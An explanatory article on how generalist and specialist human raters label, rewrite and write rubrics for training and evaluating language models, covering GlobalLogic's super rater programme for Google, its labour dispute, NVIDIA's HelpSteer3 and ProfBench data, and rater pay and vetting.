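# Generalist raters and specialist "super raters" in human feedback for language models

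## What are generalist raters and super raters?

Developers first train a language model, the kind of program behind chatbots such as Google's Gemini and OpenAI's ChatGPT, to predict text. They train it on an enormous amount of writing until it can continue almost any passage plausibly. That does not yet make it an assistant, because a plausible continuation of a question can be another question, or a wrong answer of the sort people post on forums. So companies pay people, called raters, to compare, score, correct or rewrite what the model writes. Some companies call them annotators, labellers or AI tutors.

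Generalist raters are hired without any subject requirement and work on any topic, while specialist raters are hired for a degree, a profession or a tested skill. "Super rater" is a job title from one programme, run for Google's AI products by GlobalLogic, a Hitachi-owned engineering company. Super raters are the better qualified and better paid of the programme's two tiers, but they don't necessarily know the subject they are rating. One with a master's degree in creative writing may well get a question about medicine, and in December 2024 GlobalLogic told its raters to stop skipping such questions just because they lacked the knowledge.

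### One item, from prompt to trained model

Raters call one unit of work an item, which is usually a prompt with one or two model answers. Suppose the prompt is "Can I take ibuprofen with my blood pressure tablets?" and there are two answers. Answer A warns that ibuprofen can raise blood pressure and weaken several common blood pressure drugs, and recommends asking a pharmacist. Answer B is warmer and better organised, but tells the user not to worry. The rater reads both, perhaps looks something up, and records the judgement that A is better as a preference label, which sometimes includes a strength such as "slightly" or "much".

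A single label does very little. The company collects many thousands of them and uses them to train a second model, the reward model, which takes a prompt and an answer and puts out one number, the reward. Training it requires some link between rewards and choices. The usual link is a formula that the statisticians Ralph Bradley and Milton Terry published in 1952 for ranking things by paired comparison:

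P(A preferred to B) = 1 / (1 + exp(−(r_A − r_B)))

Here r_A and r_B are the rewards of the two answers. The chance that a rater picks A depends only on the difference between them. It is 0.5 when the rewards are equal, and it approaches but never reaches 1 as A's reward rises further above B's. If A's reward is one point higher, the chance is 0.73, so about 73 labels in 100 should favour A.

In training, the company uses the formula in reverse to infer rewards from the raters' labels. The training procedure adjusts the reward model to make the choices raters made as probable as possible. With the same one-point gap, a label for A fits the prediction and widens the gap slightly, while a label for B contradicts it and narrows the gap with a push about 2.7 times as strong (0.73 against 0.27). Surprising labels therefore move the reward model most, whether the rater knew something unusual or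 was swayed by B's pleasant tone. The formula also has no term for who made the choice, so unless the company adds one, a pharmacist's label on the ibuprofen question counts as much as a novelist's.

The last stage is reinforcement learning from human feedback, or RLHF. The language model writes answers to new prompts, the reward model scores them, and an algorithm adjusts the language model so that high-scoring answers become more likely. Developers usually add a penalty for drifting too far from the starting model, because optimizing for the score alone tends to produce strange, badly written text that still scores well. Raters take no part in this stage. The reward model replaces them, so any pattern in their labels carries over to prompts they never saw. If raters consistently rewarded the warning about drug interactions, the model will tend to warn about other drugs too, whereas if they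 rewarded reassurance, it will tend to reassure.

### What else companies do with raters' work

Besides labelling preferences, a rater can write an answer to the ibuprofen question from scratch or rework answer B until it is right. The developer then trains the model to reproduce this demonstration word by word, which is called supervised fine-tuning. Writing a demonstration is harder than labelling a preference, because many people could recognise answer A as the more careful of the two without being able to write it. The developer can also pair a rewritten answer with the original and treat the pair as a preference label in favour of the new version.

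A rubric is a written list of criteria, often with points. For example, an answer might earn two points for naming a drug interaction and one for sending the user to a pharmacist. Another person or a model can then grade any number of answers against the rubric, applying its author's knowledge to answers the author never reads.

Finally, companies use raters to measure a finished product. A team uses the scores to judge whether the new version is better than the old one, and need not use them in training. Turing, a San Francisco company that supplies AI laboratories with data, advertised this kind of work in a 2026 job advert titled *Personal Account Generalist Raters (US)*. It wanted people to evaluate Gemini's personalised answers, partly by comparing several and picking the best. Applicants had to connect their own Google apps, such as Gmail and Google Photos, to Gemini. They also needed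 a bachelor's degree in any field or equivalent practical experience.

Picking the better of two answers looks much the same to the rater whether the choice is used to train a reward model or to report progress. According to Futurism's *AI Grunt Work*, a Google spokesperson told the Guardian that "quality raters" provide external feedback and help measure the company's systems but "do not directly impact our algorithms or models". By contrast, Ricardo Levario, a former super rater interviewed in *The Human Workforce Behind AI Wants a Union* (Fraizer, 2025), described often grading and rewriting AI responses, or drafting detailed instructions that went into training Google's products. GlobalLogic's page *AI, ML & Data Ops Solutions* offers RLHF and supervised fine-tuning as parts of an "Expert Rater Service", but doesn't name Google as a customer.

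These accounts do not completely contradict each other. "Quality raters" may mean only the people who score search results and finished products, and "directly" could exclude preference labels, which affect the language model only through the reward model. But a rewritten answer used as a demonstration goes into training about as directly as anything a rater does. Neither Google nor the workers have shown how much of the GlobalLogic raters' writing Google used that way.

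### The two tiers at GlobalLogic

GlobalLogic had evaluated search results for Google for years before it took on chatbots, and it called the people who did this work generalist raters, according to Outlook Business' *Google's AI Moderators Fired for Demanding Better Pay, Trying to Unionise*. It added a second tier, super raters, in 2023. Levario, who had worked in elementary schools for almost a decade, answered a LinkedIn recruiter looking for teachers and started on 1 May as one of the first 25 super raters. Fraizer reports that by that summer GlobalLogic was hiring up to 20 people a week, and that it turned to staffing agencies when that was not enough.

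Much of what the public knows about the programme comes from a September 2025 WIRED investigation based on interviews with current and dismissed workers. *Over 200 Google AI raters laid off* (Goreja, 2025) summarises the investigation and describes the super raters as people with advanced degrees in particular fields, including writers, teachers and creative workers. According to this account, GlobalLogic eventually hired as many as 2,000 of them. That number seems inconsistent with the workers' own count of about 1,800 raters across both tiers at the start of 2025. The most likely explanation is turnover, since the 2,000 may include everyone who ever held the job. Fraizer put the total at about 1,400 by May 2025, after hundreds of layoffs.

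Super raters do not always need an advanced degree. Press accounts often say a master's or a doctorate is required, but Fraizer writes only that super raters "usually" have one, and GlobalLogic's own recruiting supports this. In *Research & Machine Intelligence*, an advert for super raters in Austin and San Jose, GlobalLogic asked for "teaching experience or at least having a master's or PhD", along with good content writing and one to three years' experience. It specified no subject. A second GlobalLogic recruitment page, *Exciting Career Opportunity for Native English Speakers in the USA*, lists master's degrees in political science, linguistics, creative writing, content writing, arts, essay writing and scripts, or a PhD in education. That page does not use the words "super rater" or mention Google, so it may concern another client, but the profile matches the backgrounds that workers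 describe.

Nearly all of these are qualifications in explaining and writing. They help a rater judge whether an answer is clear or improve a clumsy one, but they don't help the rater decide whether ibuprofen interferes with a blood pressure drug.

According to Outlook Business, raters review, edit and rewrite Gemini's responses and AI Overviews, the machine-written summaries that Google places above its search results. Fraizer describes super raters as doing "the same kind of work" as generalists for more money. Some projects involve disturbing material. Rachael Sawyer, who came to GlobalLogic through a subcontractor, told Fraizer about helping to train a filter for hateful and violent content, including child sexual abuse material. GlobalLogic expected its content moderators to maintain 97 percent accuracy.

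### Pay

The most detailed pay figures come from the workers. In April 2025, raters of both tiers addressed the Alphabet Workers Union's *GlobalLogic Pay Parity Letter* to the heads of GlobalLogic and Google Cloud, and attached the results of a survey that employees had run among their colleagues. WIRED collected a second set of figures from its interviews.

| Group | Hourly pay | Basis | Source |
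|---|---|---|---|
| Generalist raters without a promotion | $16.00 to $19.57, average $17.47 | Workers' survey | Alphabet Workers Union |
| Super raters in the same role | $20.00 to $30.00, average $21.85 | Workers' survey | Alphabet Workers Union |
| Super raters employed directly by GlobalLogic | $28 to $32 | Workers' accounts to WIRED | Goreja |
| Super raters hired later through third parties | $18 to $22 | Workers' accounts to WIRED | Goreja |

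GlobalLogic has published no pay scale to check these figures against, but the two sets broadly agree. The letter also says some super raters started at $28 to $32 in 2023. Fraizer reports that subcontractors made around two-thirds of their colleagues' wages after the agencies took their cut, which is consistent with the WIRED figures. The two sets differ only at the low end, where the survey shows no super rater paid less than $20, but WIRED's sources say some agency hires were paid $18.

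Super raters in the survey earned on average 25 percent more than generalists, or a little over four dollars an hour more. The super raters' average is much closer to the agency rate than to the 2023 starting rate, so GlobalLogic seems to have paid most later recruits considerably less for the same title. If the $18 figure is right, some super raters with advanced degrees earned less than the best-paid generalists. Of the promoted workers in the survey, 70 percent had received no raise.

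Both tiers still earned more than the lowest-paid US data workers. *Ghost Workers in the AI Machine*, a survey of 160 US data workers by the union AWU-CWA and TechEquity, reports a median wage of $15 an hour.

### The labour dispute

On 21 January 2025, Levario and other union members used GlobalLogic's internal social channels to send all their colleagues a survey about pay and conditions. About two weeks later, according to Fraizer, the company banned the use of those channels during working hours. Levario, a former teacher who was by then a task lead, filed a whistleblower complaint with Hitachi and was fired by GlobalLogic in February.

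*Alphabet AI workers were illegally silenced about pay, complaint alleges* (Eidelson, 2025) reported that the Alphabet Workers Union filed a complaint on 18 February with the National Labor Relations Board (NLRB), the US agency that enforces employees' right to act together over working conditions. The union described a group of around 1,800 employees who rate, label and train for Google's AI products. It accused GlobalLogic of forbidding talk about wages in online forums where other non-work topics were welcome, and of firing Levario for starting such talk. Levario said management cited a breach of the new policy on social channels.

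A recording heard by journalists supports part of the workers' account. In it, a GlobalLogic manager encouraged staff to share memes and jokes, but said that talk about money, days off and benefits was not "work-appropriate to share with everyone". Fraizer explains that an employer that lets people chat about non-work topics on the job must, by law, also let them discuss their working conditions. The recording doesn't establish why GlobalLogic fired Levario. A second super rater, Michael Bailey, lost his job after sharing the audio of his own disciplinary meeting in a private chat for union members.

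In August 2025, more than 200 contractors working on Google's AI products were laid off without warning. GlobalLogic was the firm most affected. Andrew Lauzon, who had joined in 2024, received a termination email on 15 August and told WIRED that the only explanation he got was a "ramp-down on the project".

Some of the workers suspected that they had been training their own replacement. This is plausible, since reward models already predict ratings and developers increasingly let models grade other models' answers. According to HR Grapevine's *'Cut off'*, another summary of the WIRED investigation, internal documents reviewed by WIRED suggest that GlobalLogic was developing AI that could automate rating work. The claim that 200 people were let go because of this system is the workers' inference. Other workers blamed the union drive, and a simple cut in Google's orders would also fit what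 Lauzon heard. In the survey of 160 data workers, 36 percent believed they were training AI to replace their own jobs.

Google has consistently replied that other companies employ the raters. In February and May 2025, it said that Hitachi employs them and is responsible for their working conditions. In September, spokesperson Courtenay Mencini said that GlobalLogic and its subcontractors employed them, and that Google audits its suppliers against a code of conduct. Google did not address the automation claim in these statements. GlobalLogic declined to comment to both Fraizer and WIRED, so the recordings are the only evidence here of its position.

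### Where things stood in 2026

The labour board had announced no outcome in any of the three GlobalLogic cases when it last updated their public records. The February charge, the NLRB's *GlobalLogic and Hitachi, Joint Employers* (2025), alleges retaliation and coercive rules and was still open in December 2025. A charge filed on 7 March, the NLRB's *GlobalLogic and Digitive as Joint Employer/GlobalLogic and Hitachi as Joint Employer* (2025), alleges retaliation and coercive actions, a category that includes surveillance, and was still open when a lapse in federal funding closed the board's offices. The union filed the third charge, over a discharge, on 30 May. It has the same title as the February case, the NLRB's *GlobalLogic and Hitachi, Joint Employers* (2025), and the board lists it as open, with no entry after the filing.

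Such cases are slow even in normal times. The agency investigates first and prosecutes only if it finds merit. Its own judges hear the case, and their decisions can be appealed to the board's members and then to the federal courts. A worker who wins can get reinstatement and back pay but not punitive damages. For much of 2025, the board also had too few members to decide cases, after President Trump dismissed one in January.

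None of the three case titles names Google as an employer, but whether it could still be responsible for contractors is unsettled. Bloomberg Government's *Google Can Challenge Joint Employer Status After NLRB Ruling* (2026) reported in April that a three-member panel of the board had found that Google and its subcontractor Accenture Flex must bargain as joint employers with a union of writers and design analysts. The ruling does not cover raters, and Google can now contest it in court. If it stands, the argument that raters are another company's employees will be weaker.

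The programme is hard to follow after the layoffs. GlobalLogic was still marketing its Expert Rater Service in the autumn of 2026, promising "domain raters" and subject experts from industry, but that is sales copy aimed at any customer. Other firms also used the job title. Revature, a US staffing company, advertised for an *Entry Level Super Rater* with a closing date of 3 April 2026. The work was on a "GSQ Project" in which raters do every task against a timer, and a master's degree in English, journalism, psychology or a similar field was preferred but not required. Revature named neither Google nor GlobalLogic. Soho Square Solutions used almost the same text in an advert that survives as an undated repost, which makes it a weak source. In that advert, GSQ stands for Google Search Quality and the pay is $15 to $21 an hour. If the two firms were recruiting for the same project, "super rater"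 had become an entry-level title at roughly a generalist's wage.

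## How is the work divided between generalists and specialists?

GlobalLogic's two tiers did much the same work on the same topics. Most programmes that pay extra for specialists give them more specific work. They may divide the work by subject, sending physics questions to people with physics degrees, or by task, so that generalists compare answers while specialists write demonstrations and rubrics, which takes far longer. A few research projects assign both kinds of rater to the same item to see where they disagree. A programme can also combine these approaches. For example, professionals who write rubrics usually do so in their own field.

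### Separate pools for separate subjects

*HelpSteer3-Preference* (Wang, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) gives an unusually full account of how NVIDIA divided rating work by subject. The company collected preference labels on 40,476 items from more than 6,400 raters in 77 countries and regions, and anyone can download and use the data. The prompts came from ShareGPT and WildChat, two public collections of real chatbot conversations. Seventeen language models supplied the answers, with two different models answering each prompt.

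NVIDIA split the items into four subsets and set an entry bar for each. (STEM stands for science, technology, engineering and mathematics.)

| Subset | Items | Entry bar for raters | Agreement (weighted kappa) |
|---|---|---|---|
| General | 18,638 | No subject requirement | 0.896 |
| STEM | 4,918 | Degree in a relevant subject | 0.894 |
| Code | 8,857 | Work experience in software engineering | 0.897 |
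| Multilingual | 8,063 | Fluency in the language | 0.857 |

The data-labelling company Scale AI recruited the General, STEM and Code raters, and a separate vendor, Translated, recruited the Multilingual ones. The General and STEM pools had almost the same mix of countries, with 57 and 59 percent of raters in the United States and 17 percent of each pool in Britain. This suggests that Scale AI drew both pools from one workforce and chose people with suitable degrees for the STEM pool. The Code pool had a quite different mix, with a quarter of raters in the United States, a fifth in India and 15 percent in Egypt.

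Three to five raters judged each item independently, after first checking whether it should be rated at all. Raters outside the Code pool had to flag anything that required real programming, and raters in every pool had to flag requests for medical, legal, financial or insurance advice. Flagged items got no rating. The ibuprofen question would have gone unrated, since NVIDIA had no pool of doctors or pharmacists to send it to. The specialist pools covered subjects where expertise is fairly easy to hire and omitted several where a wrong answer can do serious harm.

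If the item passed, the rater chose one of seven options. Six were preferences, rating either answer slightly better, better or much better than the other. NVIDIA codes these from −3 to 3, leaving out 0, so a rater could not declare a tie. The seventh was that neither answer was valid. The rater then justified the choice in 10 to 50 words. Code raters were also told to consider whether the code had enough comments and followed an established style.

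Raters could use a search engine to check facts, but NVIDIA forbade them to use language models. A rater who pasted the item into ChatGPT would be submitting ChatGPT's preference instead of their own, and Wang and colleagues point out that models tend to give higher ratings to answers that resemble their own.

### Why the agreement figures are so high

NVIDIA filtered the labels before it published them. It threw out any item for which even one rater had called both answers invalid. For each remaining item, it kept the three labels that agreed most with one another, and dropped the item if those three were more than two points apart. It then averaged the three and rounded to a whole number. If five raters give 2, 2, 1, −1 and −3, the filter keeps 2, 2 and 1, and the item enters the dataset as a 2, with no record that two raters preferred the other answer.

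The kappas in the table measure agreement only on the labels that remained after filtering. They use quadratic weights, which penalise a disagreement by the square of its size, so a complete reversal from −3 to 3 counts 36 times as much as a one-point difference. The filter removes the large disagreements, which these weights penalise most.

When an item has five valid labels, at least three of the raters must have preferred the same answer, because none of the six preference options is a tie. Those three labels can be at most two points apart, so the item always passes the disagreement test, however divided the five raters were. Even if all five chose at random, the three closest labels would still produce a weighted kappa between 0.8 and 0.9.

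NVIDIA's raters were clearly not guessing, because reward models trained on their labels did much better than earlier ones, which random labels could not achieve. But the kappas are very little help in judging how often two raters initially agreed. The near-identical agreement in the General, STEM and Code subsets also does not show that people with degrees agree about science as readily as generalists agree about everyday questions.

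Unfiltered labels show much less agreement. Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Diverging Preferences*, obtained the individual labels behind HelpSteer2, an earlier NVIDIA collection, and found a weighted kappa of 0.389, compared with NVIDIA's filtered figure of 0.878 for its HelpSteer2 preference data. The two figures are not strictly comparable, because Zhang and colleagues inferred each preference from the difference between two separate scores, while NVIDIA's figure comes from direct comparisons. Still, the filter probably accounts for much of the gap.

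### What the specialist labels added

NVIDIA also trained separate reward models on different subsets, starting each from the same Llama model. It tested them on two benchmarks made of answer pairs in which one answer is known to be better, usually because the other contains an error. RM-Bench covers chat, maths, code and safety, and JudgeBench covers knowledge, reasoning, maths and coding. The score is the percentage of pairs in which the reward model rates the better answer higher, so random guessing would score about 50%.

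| Trained on | Items in subset | RM-Bench overall | JudgeBench overall | RM-Bench code | JudgeBench coding |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| General only | 18,638 | 77.1 | 69.7 | 63.1 | 59.5 |
| STEM only | 4,918 | 78.4 | 68.9 | 68.5 | 66.7 |
| Code only | 8,857 | 73.5 | 72.0 | 65.5 | 54.8 |
| General, STEM and Code | 32,413 | 79.9 | 73.7 | 69.3 | 66.7 |

The STEM model roughly matched the General model with about a quarter of the items, but this doesn't show that one specialist label is worth four generalist labels. The General model may have done about as well with far fewer than its 18,638 labels, and NVIDIA did not train one on a smaller sample to find out. The two pools also rated different prompts, so the topic changed along with the raters' knowledge. NVIDIA would have had to give the STEM items to generalists as well to separate the two effects.

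Nearly all of the STEM model's lead on RM-Bench comes from the code section, even though STEM raters were told to flag programming tasks and skip them. On RM-Bench maths, the two models are practically level, at 79.9 for STEM and 79.8 for General, and on JudgeBench maths the General model leads by 82.1 to 75.0. One would expect the STEM model to lead in maths if the raters' degrees were driving the result.

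Experienced software engineers labelled the data for the Code model, yet it did little better than guessing on JudgeBench's coding section, and worse than either of the models whose raters skipped code. Wang and colleagues suggest that the raters' criteria differed from those of the benchmarks. JudgeBench and RM-Bench score code only on correctness, and the solutions in RM-Bench often lack comments, as competition code tends to. NVIDIA had told its engineers to consider comments and style too.

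Another result from the same tests fits this explanation. RM-Bench classes a pair as easy when the right answer is also the longer or better formatted one, and as hard when the wrong answer is. The Code model scored 94.0 on easy pairs, the highest of any model in the comparison, but only 52.2 on hard ones, so it had apparently learned to favor longer or better formatted answers. The explanation remains a hypothesis because NVIDIA did not collect a second set of labels from engineers told to judge correctness alone. If it is right, the instructions mattered at least as much as the expertise, since an engineer who can spot a bug will still reward tidy comments when the guidelines say to.

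Results from the Multilingual subset also suggest that specialist knowledge may not explain every difference. A reward model trained on this subset alone had the best RM-Bench score of all the conventional reward models, 82.4, although its raters qualified by language and not by subject. It was also less biased toward long answers. Lengthening the wrong answer cut its success rate from 84.7 to 78.3 percent, while the rate for the model trained on the three English subsets fell from 84.6 to 59.8 percent. The Multilingual raters worked for a different vendor, Translated, and gave more hedged judgements, perhaps because of how Translated trained them, because their prompts were easier, or both.

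The model trained on all three English subsets beat each of the single-subset models in the table on both benchmarks. NVIDIA then used it as the reward model in RLHF, and the resulting language model's score on Arena Hard, a set of difficult user requests, rose from 62.4 to 87.0. The Multilingual reward model raised that score only to 69.8, although it had done well on RM-Bench. These results support collecting feedback on a wide range of subjects, but they don't show how much the raters' qualifications contributed.

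### Both kinds of rater on the same item

MultiPref, a public dataset of 10,461 comparisons, comes closer to a controlled comparison because generalists and specialists judged the same pairs of answers. *ResponseRank* (Kaufmann, Keim and colleagues, 2025) reports that each pair has four labels, two from ordinary crowdworkers and two from raters with a relevant graduate degree. All four worked independently. According to *Pairwise Calibrated Rewards for Pluralistic Alignment* (2025), they compared the answers on helpfulness, truthfulness, harmlessness and overall quality. They could call a tie, and they marked each preference as slight or clear.

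Dissenting raters were not filtered out here, and agreement was much lower than NVIDIA's figures would suggest. Zhang and colleagues report a weighted kappa of 0.268 across all four labels. Most of the disagreement they examined in MultiPref and HelpSteer2 came from issues such as length, format or an ambiguous request, which a graduate degree does not help raters resolve.

*Whose Gold?* (Jha, 2026) compared the verdicts of two crowdworkers and two specialists on each item. The specialists disagreed with each other on 50.1 percent of items, so there was often no single specialist verdict to compare. Jha therefore focused on the 2,885 items, 27.6 percent of the total, where the crowdworkers agreed with each other and so did the specialists. The two pairs reached different verdicts on 23.6 percent of these items, counting ties, and chose opposite winners on 9.2 percent.

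That 9.2 percent probably underestimates the rate for the whole dataset, because items on which each pair agrees are likely to be easier. The rate for all items ranges from 2.5 to 29.8 percent, depending on how one treats a split pair. A more serious problem is that MultiPref has only two crowdworkers per item. Two pairs of crowdworkers would also contradict each other sometimes, so without a second pair nobody can tell how much of the 9.2 percent is due to expertise.

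Jha also ranked the six language models in the dataset by the specialists' labels and by the crowdworkers' labels, and the order was the same. Paying for specialists would therefore have made no difference to a company that only wanted to know which of these models was best. Longer rankings are less likely to match because neighbouring models are closer together. Jha estimates that, with ten models, switching between the two groups of raters would change at least one position 86 percent of the time.

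Jha expects the choice of raters to matter more for reward models than for rankings, because reward models learn from individual labels rather than from an average over thousands of them. An incorrect label pushes the reward model in the wrong direction even if another label offsets it in the ranking. Jha did not train any reward models to test this.

Jha tested three language models as judges. All three agreed with the crowdworkers more often than with the specialists, by 3.7 to 6.9 percentage points. A developer who checks an automatic judge against crowdworkers' labels will therefore tend to find higher agreement than one who uses specialists' labels.

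### Professionals write the criteria, models apply them

Having four people with graduate degrees rate each item is expensive, and each of their labels covers only one pair of answers. A rubric makes better use of a specialist's time, because a model can apply it to any number of answers.

NVIDIA also worked with 38 professionals from eight countries to write the 80 tasks in *ProfBench* (Wang, Jung and colleagues, 2025), which cover chemistry, physics, finance and consulting. About 45 percent had a PhD and 18 percent an MBA, and the others had related degrees and work experience. Each professional handled a task from beginning to end, spending 10 to 20 hours on it, and could contribute at most five tasks.

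The professional first wrote the kind of request one might give a junior colleague, for a report of several pages. One finance task is to write a memo on how an international body raised money for vaccination on the capital markets. The professional then wrote between 15 and 60 criteria, each with a justification and a weight for its importance. One criterion is that the memo says breaching the body's liquidity policy could harm its credit rating. A generalist would be unlikely to notice if that point were missing, but could probably find it if told to look for it.

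Reviewers with experience in the same field checked every stage and marked 41.4 percent of the criteria as needing improvement at some point. NVIDIA banned the use of language models throughout. Finally, the professional marked whether each of three models' answers met each criterion, yes or no. Only 3 percent of the finished criteria concern style, so these rubrics differ greatly from the preferences of raters who respond to length and layout.

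Those marks are the standard for testing automatic judges. The judge receives one answer and one criterion, without the original request, and replies yes or no. NVIDIA says running the whole benchmark with OpenAI's o3 costs $12. The best judge, Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro, scored 78.2 out of 100. Judges score higher for agreeing with the professionals and lose points for favouring particular models' answers.

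People agreed with one another far more closely. NVIDIA had two more professionals from the same field re-mark 1,127 of the answers and criteria, and kappa was 0.912. Wang and colleagues mention no filtering of this sample, so the figure is probably more informative than the similar one for HelpSteer3-Preference. Much of the difficult judgement goes into choosing the criteria, after which markers only have to decide whether the answer contains a certain point. But specialists also did the re-marking, so the experiment does not show that generalists would have done it equally well.

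*DRBench Pro* (2026), another benchmark of long research reports, goes further in taking expertise out of the marking. Ten PhD-level annotators marked a sample of reports so that the researchers could compare human and automatic verdicts. The annotators were instructed to judge only what was on the page and not to fill gaps from their own knowledge. Otherwise, an expert who knew what the writer must have meant could give credit for something the report never stated. Gemini 2.5 Pro then marked all 2,304 reports for about 27 cents each.

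Medicine has the largest of these projects. For HealthBench, OpenAI's test of health conversations, 262 physicians wrote rubrics for 5,000 conversations, according to a comparison in *ClinConsensus* (2026). They produced 48,562 criteria, which GPT-4.1 applies when grading responses. Other researchers can reuse the criteria on products that did not exist when the physicians wrote them. *Does the Citation Matter?* (2026) used 41,180 physician-written criteria to grade 3,474 of Google's AI Overviews, the search summaries that GlobalLogic's raters review and edit by hand. GPT-4.1 checked each criterion in a separate request.

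Physicians supply HealthBench's criteria but do not control how the grading model interprets them, so the score depends on which model does the grading. *MeditronFO* (2026) reports that when Gemma-4-31B replaced GPT-4.1 as the grader, the same language model scored 6.4 points lower on criteria that physicians had agreed should apply across many conversations. On criteria written for a single conversation, Gemma-4-31B was more lenient than GPT-4.1. No single correction can therefore reconcile the two graders, and a HealthBench score means little unless one knows which model awarded it.

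### What specialists and generalists earned in 2026

Specialist pay is now far higher than generalist pay. *AI Labs Pay Lawyers $400 an Hour to Train Models* (PYMNTS, 2026), which draws on Bloomberg reporting, lists some of the highest advertised rates. *The AI Training Rate Card* (AITraining.jobs) is more useful for typical rates because it tracks listings on many platforms. On 4 December 2026, it had 3,988 open roles with a stated hourly rate. Explicit figures for generalists are scarcer. *How AI Labs Are Hiring People to Train Models* (Lu, 2025), a recruiting company's guide updated in April 2026, lists entry-level annotator pay as $15 an hour, the same as the median in the union survey of US data workers.

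| Work | Hourly pay | Source |
|---|---|---|
| Entry-level annotation | $15 | Lu |
| Maths and science, roles open to US residents | $90 (median) | AITraining.jobs |
| Software engineering | up to $120 | PYMNTS |
| Condensed matter physics | $170 | PYMNTS |
| Civil rights law | up to $400 | PYMNTS |

On these figures, a scientist's typical advertised rate is six times an entry-level annotator's. Pay for GlobalLogic's two tiers, which did nearly the same work, differed by only 25 percent.

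Pay for professionals varies widely between platforms, though. For law, medicine and finance roles open to US residents, AITraining.jobs found a median of $300 an hour at the data company Surge AI and $24 at Volga Partners. For law roles across all countries, platform medians ran from $20 to $141. A lawyer on a low-paying platform may earn little more than a generalist, although some of the variation must come from differences in the tasks and in where the platforms hire.

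Hourly rates also don't show how many hours a person gets. The Star's *The work of helping AI destroy work* (2026) reports that Mercor, a start-up that sells training data to AI companies, pays 30,000 contractors more than $4 million a day. That is roughly $133 a day each, or about an hour and a half of work at the $90 rate. Many of them are presumably working part-time, waiting for a project, or earning much less than advertised.

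### What generalists still do

A person can move between specialist and generalist work within days. 凤凰网's Chinese-language feature *他们的新工作，是教AI取代自己* (2026) describes a former journalist and content marketer, under the pseudonym Katya, who joined a Mercor project after AI had taken over much of her field. Several hundred people on the project were writing prompts, ideal answers and detailed criteria, and each task took hours. The project stopped two days after she started, and Mercor later cancelled it. A few days after that, the company offered her a different job scoring conversations between a chatbot and its users, many of whom seemed to be practising English in Malaysia and Vietnam. She had to judge whether the chatbot had followed instructions and struck the right tone.

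Generalists compare answers to everyday requests, check whether an answer did what the user asked, rate its tone and clarity, and evaluate search results. This work is still common, even though some companies, including xAI, have shifted their hiring towards specialists. General items make up 46 percent of the HelpSteer3-Preference dataset, more than any other subset. On Prolific, a British platform that researchers and AI companies use to find participants, experts account for only 30 percent of participants, according to PYMNTS.

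Generalists also test how well products work in their own lives. In Turing's project on Gemini's personalised answers, for example, raters judge whether the answers accurately reflect their own messages, plans and habits. Professional expertise would give them no advantage in this task.

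## How do programmes decide who is an expert in what?

Before a company can send physics questions to physicists, it has to find out which of its raters are physicists. It usually hires quickly and remotely, from thousands of applicants. Specialist work can also pay several times as much as generalist work, which gives applicants a reason to exaggerate their expertise. Companies can look at people's backgrounds, ask them what they know, test them, or watch how well they rate. In general, the more directly a check measures whether a person can judge a particular item, the more it costs.

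### Degrees, CVs and work experience

A degree is evidence that a university once considered someone competent in a subject. Filtering applicants by degree is cheap because they enter their degrees in a form and software sorts them. Confirming a degree with the university takes longer and costs money, so a company that is hiring quickly may accept the CV without checking it. Even a genuine degree can be decades old, and requiring one leaves the company with fewer applicants, who expect more pay.

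Research projects differ widely in what they require of an expert. *RAVEL* (2026), a study of how well language models write, used 36 "experts in writing" with at least a bachelor's degree. Most had studied subjects such as literature, history or journalism, but seven came from engineering fields such as energy or computer science, where a degree is not evidence of writing skill.

*LMR-BENCH* (2025), which tests whether AI agents can reproduce language-model research, set a much stricter standard. Each of its 30 annotators had to meet two of three conditions: a PhD or several peer-reviewed publications, at least two first-author papers at leading venues in the past five years, and a record of reviewing for such venues or similar standing. These conditions fit the work closely, because the annotators dealt with the kind of papers they write themselves. But few people meet them, and annotating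 one paper took about five hours. Three experts examined each of the 40 papers independently.

Work experience shows that a person has done the job and been paid for it, which a degree can't show. *Eye of Judgement* (2025), an evaluation of Russian-speaking language models, required professional practice as well as a suitable education. Its experts included screenwriters, university lecturers, and lawyers with substantial practice. They also had to use language models and know roughly how developers fine-tune them, since a good lawyer may not know what a useful training example looks like. These requirements are hard to check, because somebody has to read the portfolio or call the employer, and job titles are easy to inflate.

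### One physicist, three questions

Suppose a programme admits a rater with a PhD in condensed matter physics (the study of solids and liquids) and a thesis on superconductors. It puts her in a general science pool, similar to the single STEM pool NVIDIA had for HelpSteer3. She is then given three items to rate.

The first question is why no white dwarf, the dense remnant of a dead star, can be much heavier than 1.4 Suns. Answer A is that the pressure of tightly packed electrons holds the star up, but stops rising fast enough to balance gravity as the electrons approach the speed of light. Answer B is that a heavier star runs out of heat. She has never studied white dwarfs, but the same theory describes electrons in metals, so she correctly prefers A. Her degree would help much less with a question about which galaxy survey gives the most reliable distances, although that is also astrophysics.

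In the second item, a user has read that a drug trial reported p = 0.03 and asks what that means. According to answer A, there is a 3 percent chance that the drug doesn't work. According to answer B, if the drug did nothing, a result at least this strong would still turn up 3 percent of the time. B is right, but the rater may choose A because it is shorter and sounds more natural, and she may have read p-values for years without needing the distinction. A programme would find this mistake hard to catch because she doesn't realise she is out of her depth.

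In the third, a parent asks how much paracetamol to give a child who weighs 12 kilograms. Answer A multiplies 12 by 15 milligrams and gets 180, while answer B multiplies 12 by 50 and gets 600. She can easily confirm that both calculations are correct, but choosing between the answers requires knowing the safe dose per kilogram, which physics courses don't teach. B's dose is more than three times the usual maximum.

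Suppose, for illustration, that she has a 95 percent chance of picking the better answer on the first item, about the star, 75 percent on the second, and 55 percent on the third, about the drug. Her average is 75 percent, which is 20 points too low for the star and 20 points too high for the drug. A programme that knows only her degree has even less information about her, because it is relying on the average for everyone with that degree.

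Programmes can narrow the gap by asking for a specialism as well as a degree. xAI's *Space Science Tutor*, a job advert offering $45 to $75 an hour, accepts a master's or PhD in physics but also requires expertise in a branch of space science, such as cosmology or planetary science. The superconductor physicist would have the degree but probably not the specialism. Tutors then choose problems in their own specialism that they can solve confidently.

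### Asking, interviewing and testing

The cheapest method is to have applicants tick their skills on a list. These self-reports are least reliable when ticking a skill leads to better-paid work. Even honest answers can be ambiguous, because an applicant who ticks "statistics" may have taken one undergraduate course or spent a career in the field. xAI's space science tutors choose individual problems, which requires a more precise judgement, but they are still assessing their own expertise.

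Mercor has applicants talk to an AI interviewer. Such a system can question a thousand people at once for little more than the cost of running the model, and unlike a form, it can ask follow-up questions. But it measures how well someone talks about a subject, so a nervous expert may do badly, while a fluent applicant with shallow knowledge, or one who reads out answers from a second AI, may do well. The interviewer also has to recognise a good answer. This is hardest in subjects where models are weak, and companies often need human experts most in those subjects. A company could check whether its interviews work by comparing applicants' scores with how accurately they later rate.

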